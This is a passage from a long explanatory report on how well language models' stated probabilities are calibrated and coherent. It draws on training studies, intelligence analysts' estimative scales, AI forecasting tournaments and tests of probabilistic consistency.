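They address this by teaching the model a wide range of figures before reinforcement learning starts. They have it answer each question 50 times and set the target for each answer halfway between the overall success rate and that answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which still averages 60%. The training set includes equal numbers of examples for every target value. Starting reinforcement learning from the resulting model improved calibration and discrimination with all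 five methods they tried, across 16 sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. LoVeC's graded examples may have had a similar benefit, since they showed the model many different scores before reinforcement learning began.

### Beyond encyclopedic facts

LoVeC and CURE both rely on facts that someone can look up. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of logarithmic reward to a four-billion-parameter model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They applied the training only to the tokens involved in the confidence scores, to avoid changing the reports. For single sentences, the ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239 and the AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633.

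Training on labelled examples alone didn't help at all in this case (0.446 and 0.552). Each sentence was labelled only as right or wrong. If 80% of some kind of sentence are right, a model that imitates such labels faithfully will give the top score 80% of the time and the bottom score 20% of the time, but never 8 out of 10. Training with a reward avoids this, because the reward depends on how the score compares with the outcome, and a score of 8 earns the most on average.

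The trained scores helped identify better sentences, but a high score didn't guarantee that a sentence was supported. The reference reports supported 42% of all the sentences, 56% of those with a score of at least 8, and 64% of the 53 with a score of 10. A reader who took 10 out of 10 as near certainty would have been wrong about a third of the time.

An AI judge also supplied the labels, as in LoVeC and CURE, and a model can learn a judge's mistakes along with the facts. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore had three clinicians rate 50 of the reports. The model's confidence in whole reports had a correlation of 0.27 with the clinicians' ratings, up from 0.07 before training, so some of the gain also appears when humans judge the reports. LoVeC's results are somewhat reassuring too, because its GRPO version learned from a small model's grades but still did well against GPT-4o's.

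Training a model on one subject can also improve its calibration on another. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. Its calibration error on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was then similar to that of the much larger Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

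The same researchers also found a way to train a model to give figures for individual steps of a solution without labelling the steps, using only whether the final answer was right. They tested the figures by measuring how much the ratio of correct to incorrect claims improves when a reader ignores claims whose figures fall below a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. The gain was 0.183 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio improved by about 20% and 2%. On whole answers, the gain was 0.806, so judging individual steps remained much harder.

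All the models trained in these studies have nine billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. Larger models might gain less from training, because some already write good figures without special training. DeepSeek Flash reached an AUROC of 0.884 on lists of claims, which is higher than anything CURE achieved, but the task was easier and included only five false claims. Larger models might instead gain more, if they contain more information about their own errors that training could teach them to use.

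## How have stated probabilities fared for claims about the future?

A long answer can also contain predictions, such as "Traffic through the Suez Canal will recover next year (75%)". Readers can't yet look up whether a prediction is true, so they depend more on the stated probability. Intelligence analysts have had this problem for decades, and some put probabilities on single judgements inside long reports. Their record is the closest human comparison for inline probabilities.

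### From "serious possibility" to a scale

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had about 65% in mind, but the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the phrase, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

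Kent proposed five phrases, each with its own range. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. He had first tried eleven levels, but decided that the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. He also reserved the word "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose chances nobody could estimate. A model told to put a percentage after every sentence has to give a number even for those events.

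Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision. He admitted that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning. Lay readers do vary widely in how they interpret phrases that express probability.

*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a 1976 trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Analysts added percentages to selected reports to show how likely each judgement was to be valid, and letters from A to C to show their confidence in the source material. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages but not the letters. DIA then dropped the letters and put percentages on all major judgements in one series of reports.

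The practice faded within a few years, and Marchio suggests this was mainly because the officials who had pushed for it left. One analyst who wrote such reports also blamed poor training and the failure to track which judgements had proved accurate. Without that record, nobody could check whether the judgements DIA rated at 70% came true about 70% of the time.

US agencies now follow a common standard, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It has seven probability ranges, each with two permitted phrases, so "likely" and "probable" both mean 55% to 80%.

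### Likelihood and confidence

ODNI also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement, which depends on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to a research note from the US National Intelligence University (NIU), the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used confidence levels without explaining them.

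The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, makes a similar distinction with two formal scales. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the evidence for a finding and how far that evidence agrees. Its likelihood scale expresses probability, and authors use it where they can quantify the uncertainty. The same words can mean different things on different scales:

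| Kent, 1964 | US intelligence standard | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
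| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

Unlike US analysts, IPCC authors combine the likelihood and confidence scales in a sentence. Their 2021 report gives a "very likely" range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. The range runs from 2°C, with high confidence, to 5°C, with medium confidence. The authors were surer of their grounds for the lower limit than for the upper one.

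A single probability can't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose an answer gives a 70% chance that a strike by canal pilots will end within a week. That figure might be based on 1,000 similar strikes, of which 700 ended within a week, or on only ten, of which seven did. If the next three strikes all last longer than a week, the first figure falls to 69.8% and the second to 54%. Someone who has to bet today should treat the two figures alike, but someone who can wait or look for more evidence has much more reason to do so in the second case.

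An inline "(70%)" therefore leaves out useful information even when it is a good probability. The reader also has to know whether it expresses likelihood or confidence, in the IPCC's terms, since some scores, such as those from Yuan and colleagues' search agent, are closer to confidence.

### Fifteen Canadian analysts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 predictions by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions of the analysts' reports had a number from 0 to 10 beside each forecast. In one forecast, it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The finished reports left out the numbers, so policymakers saw only the words.

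Two experts from outside the division determined whether the forecast events had occurred. The forecasts discriminated very well between events that occurred and events that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.94. Using the overall rate of occurrence as the probability for every event would have produced a Brier score of 0.240 (lower is better). The analysts' discrimination reduced that score by 0.182 and their miscalibration added 0.016, for a final score of 0.074.

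Most of the miscalibration came from too much caution. On average, the figures were about 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%, and the analysts were more cautious about hard questions and about ones that mattered more to policymakers. Mistakes in coding the outcomes probably don't explain the caution, because random errors make good forecasters look overconfident. Some errors are likely, since the two experts disagreed on 10% of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

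Because the bias was consistent, Mandel and Barnes could correct much of it afterwards by converting each probability to odds and raising the odds to the power of 2.2. This changed a forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) to about 92% (11 to 1). The typical gap between forecasts and outcomes fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose the power using the same forecasts they tested it on, so new forecasts might not improve as much. A simpler version that kept to the unit's own scale turned 9 out of 10 into 10 out of 10, and it is risky to tell a policymaker that something is certain.

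The researchers could score only 39% of the analysts' 3,881 judgements. A quarter were explanations, and 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"). Some of the remaining forecasts used words such as "could", which the unit considered too vague to express as a number. About 20% of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome. Assigning the vague forecasts a probability of 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so leaving them out doesn't explain the good result.

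Easy subjects could also explain the good results, since analysts choose most of what they predict. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts and could code 2,013 of them, this time converting words such as "likely" into numbers. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence, and found no support for easy topics being the main reason. For instance, the most authoritative judgements in the reports showed as much skill as the rest.

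### Why other officials did worse

Security officials can also be badly overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzes more than 60,000 probabilities from nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Each official judged 30 to 40 survey statements, mostly about current facts but some about the future. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The error was larger at 90%, so the officials were especially prone to believing false statements. If they had been less certain about every statement, 96% of them would have scored better.

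Other studies of intelligence reports have found mixed results. Miller found that 199 US judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time, as *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* recounts. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from US reports and found them overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. It also compared the reports with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, but a published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, disputes that the market was more accurate. The Canadian record therefore shows how accurate such probabilities can be, but other agencies may do worse.

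The most obvious difference between the Canadian analysts and the surveyed officials is how much work went into each probability. The officials gave quick answers to questions that someone else chose. The Canadians were specialists who wrote about their own regions, usually after consulting other experts, and a manager reviewed each forecast. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend a forecast to sceptical readers also encouraged caution. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, and the choice of questions could matter as much as the review.

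The Canadian analysts succeeded without systematic feedback on their accuracy, but feedback may still help. In the survey study, just two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. A typical page of the Canadian reports contained several predictive judgements, but the 3,881 judgements from 15 analysts average only about 260 each over almost seven years. An AI model can write 260 in minutes.

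An ordinary AI answer doesn't go through the kind of review the Canadian unit's forecasts did. No manager questions the 75% on canal traffic, and no specialist has to defend it later. The model may do some research before it writes, but a figure added in passing is probably more like the officials' quick survey answers than a reviewed forecast.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

When people give them well-defined questions, the best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as skilled humans. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for bots, which are programs that use language models to make forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. For an event that happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

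100 × ln(b/h),

where b is the probability from the bot team and h is the probability from the human team. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03. This means they typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, such as 57% where the professionals gave 70%. At −0.26, the bots' equivalent of 70% is 69.8%.

The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the teams may not have been equal, since the p-value implies that the true gap could plausibly be around six points in either direction. Individual bots were also weaker than the bot team. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

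Other contests show similar progress. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company. AI systems finished first and second, AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that AI systems likely match people with exceptional forecasting records on that benchmark.

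For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows some forecasters the market price, which is itself a good forecast and is not available to an ordinary answer. *The Copier Line*, a critical analysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects to AI systems relying on market prices, though the firm has an interest here because it sells human forecasts.

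These rankings don't show whether events the bots put at 70% happen 70% of the time, because an overall score combines calibration with discrimination. The Canadian analysts, for example, would have had the same Brier score with perfect calibration and a slightly smaller credit for discrimination (0.166 instead of 0.182). The scores also don't show whether a bot's forecasts on related questions are consistent with each other.

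The evidence of calibration is more direct for crowds. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some highly consequential areas. This is encouraging for forecasts that pool many opinions, but it is weak evidence about a single figure from one model.

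### Predictions made in passing

Suppose the canal prediction reads "Traffic will recover next year as shipping companies return (75%)." Traffic could mean the number of ships or their total tonnage, and a recovery could mean any increase or a return to an earlier level. It is also unclear whether the prediction would be right if traffic rose for some other reason. A tournament question would name a statistic, a threshold, a date and a source. Even so, Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions in the spring of 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. Many more predictions in ordinary prose would probably have to be discarded, as happened with the Canadian reports.

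A bot also does much more work on each figure than a model normally would when writing a report. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the exact rules for deciding the outcome, background information, a summary of recent news and the date. Before giving a probability, the bot must write out how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no. It generally does this five times and combines the results.

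Models seem to forecast better when they reason more. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning settings, and all eight did better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average score against the other Metaculus bots was 11.3 at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one. A model that writes thirty predictions in one answer may do only a small part of that reasoning for each.

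Predictions in prose also differ from tournament questions. In the spring tournament, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved to no, and the bots' standard prompt includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. In prose, a model chooses what to predict and usually states the outcome it expects, often because it fits the argument. It may never consider how the prediction could fail. The surveyed officials' tendency to believe false statements suggests that this is a danger for people, though it may not apply equally to models. The mix of easy and hard predictions will also differ, so a bot's tournament calibration might not carry over to prose even if its skill did.

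No published study appears to have collected the predictions that AI models make in passing, along with their stated probabilities, and scored them against later events. The closest equivalent is Stastny and Lehner's work on human reports, which found poor calibration and so gives reason for caution. Good tournament results show that a model can forecast well under favourable conditions, but a model may not have done comparable work before putting 75% after a sentence about canal traffic.

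A user could recreate some of those conditions by having the model turn each important prediction into a question with a deadline and a clear test, then research and forecast each question separately. This would take far more computation than adding a number to a sentence, but it would leave forecasts that someone could score later. The Canadian researchers needed such a record to discover that their analysts' 75% should have been about 92%.

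## Do the figures fit together across related claims?

Forecasting tournaments score each probability separately, as do most tests of inline probabilities. But the claims in a long answer often depend on each other. An account of the Suez Canal's opening, for example, might give a date, name some guests, and then repeat both in a summary sentence. The probabilities attached to these claims could each look reasonable alone but together break the rules of probability. Even if they follow the rules, they may not determine how likely the whole answer is to be right.

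### What ten claims at 90% imply

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a well-founded probability of 90%. The expected number of false claims is one, because each claim adds 0.1. This is true no matter how the claims depend on each other.

The probability that all ten are true does depend on how they are related. It can't be more than 0.9, because "all ten are true" includes each of the ten claims. To find the lower limit, add up the chances of error. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most 10 × 0.1 = 1, since the sum counts any case with several errors more than once. So the chance that all ten are true could be as low as 0. For claims with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the limits are

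max(0, 1 − sum of (1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ smallest pᵢ.

If ten claims are each 90% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true can be anywhere from 0 to 90%. It is 90% if all the claims come from one source that is either entirely right or entirely wrong. It is 0 if exactly one of ten equally likely suspects is guilty and each claim clears a different suspect, because one claim must then be false. If the claims are independent, the probability is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

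| How the ten claims are related | Expected false claims | Chance that all are true | Chance of two or more false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true or all false together | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Independent | 1 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Exactly one always false | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Higher figures narrow the range. Ten claims at 99% each are all true with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99. If one error tends to lead to others, as in the SALT tasks, an answer is more likely to be entirely right than it would be if errors were independent, but it has more errors when it is wrong.

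The probabilities of two claims also limit the probability that both are true. If the claim that Lesseps founded the canal company has a probability of 99% and the claim that he died in 1904 has a probability of 50%, the probability of both must be between 49% and 50%. Its exact value is the probability of the first claim times the probability of the second given the first. Researchers test this conjunction rule along with the two rules from the Suez Canal example, which cover claims that include others (entailment) and denials (negation).

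### Believing every sentence but not the book

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in a new book but writes in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but if every statement in the book is true, the preface is wrong. This is called the preface paradox.

There is no conflict if the author thinks in probabilities. If the book has 1,000 independent claims, each with a probability of 99%, the author has excellent grounds for each claim but should also expect about ten errors. The chance of no errors is about 1 in 23,000.

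Suppose every claim in a text is marked 95% or more. A reader who accepts each claim as true, along with whatever follows from them together, has to accept that the whole text is true. If the text has twenty independent claims at 95%, the chance of this is only 36%. A reader can rely on any one claim without relying on all twenty at once, and an argument that needs all twenty is much weaker than any of its steps.

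Language models can make this mistake. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether two people would probably both be at a party, given that each probably would be. That doesn't follow, since two independent chances of 60% give only a 36% chance of both. On average, models rejected the inference 52% of the time, and 39% of the time when the statements described one person doing two things. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected nearly all of the inferences in both forms, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rejection rate fell from 96% to 56%. The researchers turned off reasoning wherever they could, and the test used words instead of numbers, so it is only indirect evidence about written percentages.

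### Deleting claims until the rest is safe

Some readers need a text that is probably right throughout. Conformal methods produce one by deleting the least certain claims, and they choose the cut-off so that the remaining text meets a stated error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto applied the idea to language models in 2024. To get texts with at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims, one could proceed as follows:

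1. Collect 99 answers to the kind of question users will ask. Split them into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and check which claims are true.
2. For each answer, record the highest score on any false claim, or zero if there are none. Deleting every claim up to that score would leave only true ones.
3. Sort the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the cut-off.
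4. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores no higher than the cut-off.

The highest score on a false claim in a new answer is unknown. If the new answer resembles the old ones, that score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when ranked with the old scores. So there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the cut-off, in which case the cut-off removes every false claim. With n checked answers and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the recorded score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

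This reasoning doesn't require the scores to be calibrated or coherent. It works even with random scores, but poor scores force the method to delete more. If a model, like Writer A, gives every claim 80%, the method must delete either everything or nothing. If ten or more of the 99 answers contain a false claim, it deletes everything. The guarantee still holds, because an empty text contains no false claims.

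The guarantee is also an average over all questions of that kind and over the possible choices of the 99 checked answers. The error rate could be much higher for biographies of obscure people if it is lower for those of famous ones. A claim counts as "true" if the checker accepted it, so a lenient checker weakens the guarantee. New questions that differ from the old ones weaken it too. The 90% applies to the remaining text as a whole, not to each claim in it. Other versions limit the share of false claims in the text instead of the chance that it has any.

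### Multiplying the figures into one score

Another approach keeps all the claims and combines their figures into a probability for the whole. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that carry out long tasks. The method starts with the claim that the agent succeeded. A model breaks this into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced", and gathers evidence for and against each from the record of the agent's work. The model then gives each claim a probability in a separate request, and the method multiplies these probabilities.

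Multiplying the probabilities is correct if the claims are independent given the record, an assumption the researchers describe as a simplification. A misunderstanding of the task could make several claims false at once, and the product would then be too low.

The product was still much better calibrated than a direct answer. With Qwen 3.8 27B as the judge, these were the results on three collections of tasks:

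| Tasks | Calibration error, asked directly | Calibration error, product | AUROC, asked directly | AUROC, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Business workflows | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tasks using supplied skills | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Some of this improvement may come from the arithmetic alone. The direct figures were far too high, and multiplying automatically lowers them. Six claims at 95% give a product of 74%. That would explain why calibration improved so much while the ability to separate successes from failures hardly changed or got worse. However, King and colleagues report that the gains remained after a separate correction for overconfidence. They also found that breaking the task into claims helped little by itself. When the model was given the claims and evidence but produced one overall figure, its calibration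 error in a development test was 0.35, versus 0.10 for the product.

A reader could multiply the inline probabilities in a long answer in the same way, but the result would depend even more on the assumption that the claims are independent. A biography can have 35 claims, and multiplying that many probabilities also compounds the small errors in each one.

### What happens when models answer related questions

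Researchers have mostly tested coherence by asking a model related questions in separate requests and checking the answers against each other. An early example is Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. For each pair, they combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of these was

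P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

None of the models was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were close to zero on average. Those with one extra added term were too high, and those with two were further off, as in similar experiments on people.

Pulling every figure towards 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose the model's underlying probabilities are 30% for A, 20% for B but not A, and 50% for A or B. Moving each a tenth of the way to 50% gives 32%, 23% and 50%, so the first two add up to 5 percentage points more than the third. The same pull would not show up in a negation test, because it raises one figure by as much as it lowers the other.

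Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten rules of probability to forecasts. They measured incoherence as the profit that a bettor could guarantee by treating the forecasts as prices. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning a presidential election, someone can bet against both and profit whoever wins. For a claim with probability a and its denial with probability b, the guaranteed profit is

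−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

which is zero when a and b add up to 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a test. For 89% and 1% it is about 0.06, although the total is also 10 points off. This measure treats errors near 0% and 100% as more serious, which makes sense because going from 1% to 11% makes an event eleven times as likely.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation test on 58% of questions from forecasting websites and the rewording test on 56%. It failed the conjunction test on only 24%, but that test is easier to pass because it only requires the probability given for "A and B" to fall within limits set by the probabilities given for A and B, and those limits can be far apart.

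More coherent models also tended to be better forecasters. The link was strongest for a version of the conjunction rule that uses the probability of B given A, and so allows only one correct value for the probability of A and B together. Violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on website questions and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For negation the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so not every coherence test is a useful sign of accuracy. Part of the link may be that stronger models do better at both coherence and forecasting.

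Matta, Naphade and Zou tested entailment in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), using questions that take two steps to answer. They asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, the full question, and separately gave it the correct answer to the first step and asked only for the second. They expected confidence to be at least as high on the shorter question. It was lower for 31% of questions when they measured confidence by resampling, and for 4.9% when the model stated it as a figure.

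The stated figures looked more coherent only because nearly all of them were close to 100%. For the same reason, they satisfied the product form of the conjunction rule fairly well, since 1 = 1 × 1. They did badly when the researchers drew 16 answers to each of a set of factual questions. The model gave high figures to many different answers to the same question, though at most one could be right, so the figures' total missed 100% by about 500 percentage points on average. Resampling also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated figures did, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.559.

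The 31% probably overstates the incoherence, however. With only 16 samples, some differences arise by chance. A coherent model could also fail the test, because although the hint helps a model that would have got the first step right, it can make a mistaken model less confident. Suppose the question is where a certain opera's composer was born, and the model wrongly identifies the composer as Bizet and confidently answers Paris, his birthplace. If the hint then names Verdi as the composer, and the model has little confidence in any birthplace for Verdi, its confidence in its answer should fall.

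Negation tests avoid this problem. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, took 160 pieces of text, each of which fits exactly one of three labels, and asked for the probability that a given label applied and that it didn't. These are the results for 480 such pairs:

| Source of the figure | Average distance of the total from 100% | Pairs where both answers fell on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
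| Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text | 6.4 points | 32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 12.2 points | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of "yes" as the first token | 29.3 points | about 200 |

In 196 pairs, Qwen's token probabilities implied that both a statement and its denial were false. Its stated probabilities were more than 10 points off in only 12% of pairs, but those errors were large. Jev's errors were about five times larger than random variation between repeated requests would explain. Its probabilities for the three labels were also too high, adding up to 114% on average. Li and colleagues had switched off Qwen's reasoning, so it might do better with it on.

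### Two routes to the same probability

The broadest recent test of strong models is from October 2026. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compared a model's direct answer with one calculated from its answers to smaller questions. In one example, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and nobody knows whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The records imply a 25.8% chance that it is careful. The chance of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

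0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A coherent model should give the same answer by both routes, whether or not its figures are right. Potash asked each question in a separate request, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. He measured the gap between answers in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A gap of 0.08 is the difference between 50% and about 52%, and a gap of 0.37 is the difference between 50% and about 59%.

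| Model | Average gap | Multi-part claims described in words | Fault diagnosis described in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The gaps nearly disappeared on simpler problems that supplied every number, so the models can do the calculation. They were largest when a claim had several parts that all had to be true and the evidence came in phrases such as "almost always correct". One such claim was that an invented publisher has its headquarters in a certain building and publishes a certain author, whose books cover certain subjects. Sentences in ordinary reports are more like this claim than like the problems with numbers. Most models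 had small gaps when they diagnosed a faulty pump from a verbal description, so verbal evidence alone doesn't explain the large gaps.

Some of the gaps came from unstable answers. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings to separate random changes from lasting disagreement. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink it. More of Gemini's gap persisted across all three wordings. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the calculated ones and Gemini's lower, so no single correction would work for all models. Nor would one work for all of a single model's answers, since the gaps varied widely from item to item.

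Larger gaps went with larger errors. In every model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as those with a gap of 0.1 or less, although GPT and Opus had only a handful of gaps that large. Potash notes that part of this is unavoidable, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. For the same reason, a large gap can reveal a bad figure even when nobody has the correct answer, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. For every model, the calculated answer was closer to the truth on less than half of the items.

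### Figures written in one text

Results from separate requests may not apply to inline probabilities, because a model writing a long answer has its earlier claims and figures as input. It could use them to keep later figures consistent, for example by giving a summary a lower probability than the claims it combines. It could also repeat the last figure. A model that writes 95% after every claim always satisfies the entailment rule and the conjunction limits, but its figures are as uninformative as Writer A's.

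The meaning of each figure may also vary. Suppose an answer states that Lesseps founded the canal company (90%) and then that this success won him the backing to dig in Panama (80%). The 80% might be the probability that the second claim is true if the first one is, or its probability with the first claim still in doubt. If every figure assumes that all the earlier claims are true, multiplying the figures gives the probability that the whole text is true, even if the claims depend on each other. Otherwise, multiplying is correct only in special cases, such as when the claims are independent. Adding up the chances of error, however, gives the expected number of false claims only if no figure assumes the earlier claims are true. Asking for a percentage after each sentence doesn't specify which of these probabilities the model should write.

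Zhang and colleagues, who trained the LoVeC models, tested whether earlier scores affect later ones. They used a fixed text, so the model only had to add a score after each sentence. In the normal version it could see the scores it had given to the previous sentences, and in the other version they were hidden. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on WildHallu, on a scale of 100:

| Training method | Earlier scores | Rank correlation | Calibration error (ECE-M) | Brier score |
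|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Visible | 57.0 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| GRPO | Hidden | 43.0 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| DPO | Visible | 60.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| DPO | Hidden | 52.3 | 6.2 | 7.2 |

Hiding the scores made every measure worse. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own statement that a model's confidence is "not affected by previously assigned confidence scores". The researchers suggest that an earlier score serves as an anchor, helping the model judge the current sentence rather than the whole passage so far. But the models had learned from texts with a score after every sentence, so performance may have dropped simply because a text without scores was unfamiliar. The experiment also measured accuracy, not coherence. Earlier scores could help a model find the right level of confidence for a subject without making its figures for related claims fit together.

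A direct test would have models write long answers with inline probabilities, on subjects where related claims come up naturally. An answer might name the year of an event early on, give the exact date later and then combine several facts in its conclusion. Researchers could check whether these figures follow the rules of probability, then ask the same model about each claim in a separate request and see whether those figures are more coherent or less. They could also change an early figure from 95% to 60% and have the model continue. Figures for claims that depend on the changed one should fall, while those for unrelated claims should stay the same. If all of them fell, the model would be copying the level of the earlier figures.

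The test should also include a probability that the whole answer is true and compare it with how often whole answers are true. It would need several versions of each answer to separate incoherence from random variation. Li and colleagues took a small step in this direction by also sending Jev all ten questions about a text in a single request, but Jev returns bare numbers, so this doesn't test figures written in prose.

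### Is coherence too much to ask?

Perfect coherence is an unreasonable standard for a person or a computer. Ten claims can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and 35 claims in over 34 billion. Perfect coherence would also require giving 100% to every mathematical theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. Paleka and colleagues point out that giving a candidate a 48% chance of winning in one run and 50% in the next is no reason to dismiss a model's forecasts.

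But a reader doesn't need perfect coherence. The relations that matter most in a text are simple ones, such as the one between a claim and a more specific version of it, and researchers can measure how large a violation is instead of only counting failures. Zhu and Griffiths also cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. Suppose a model gives a claim and its denial probabilities of 70% and 60%. The total is 30 points too high, and taking 15 points off each leaves 55% and 45%. The sum of the two squared errors then falls from 0.45 to 0.405 if the claim is true, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false. The improvement is 0.045 in both cases, and it is always e²/2 when the two figures add up to 1 + e.

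Under the formula, the penalty for a total that is 6.4 points off, Jev's average, is only 0.002, which is too small to worry about. The penalty for a total that is 29.3 points off, the average for Qwen's token probabilities, is 0.043, which is large for an error that could be fixed without knowing any facts.

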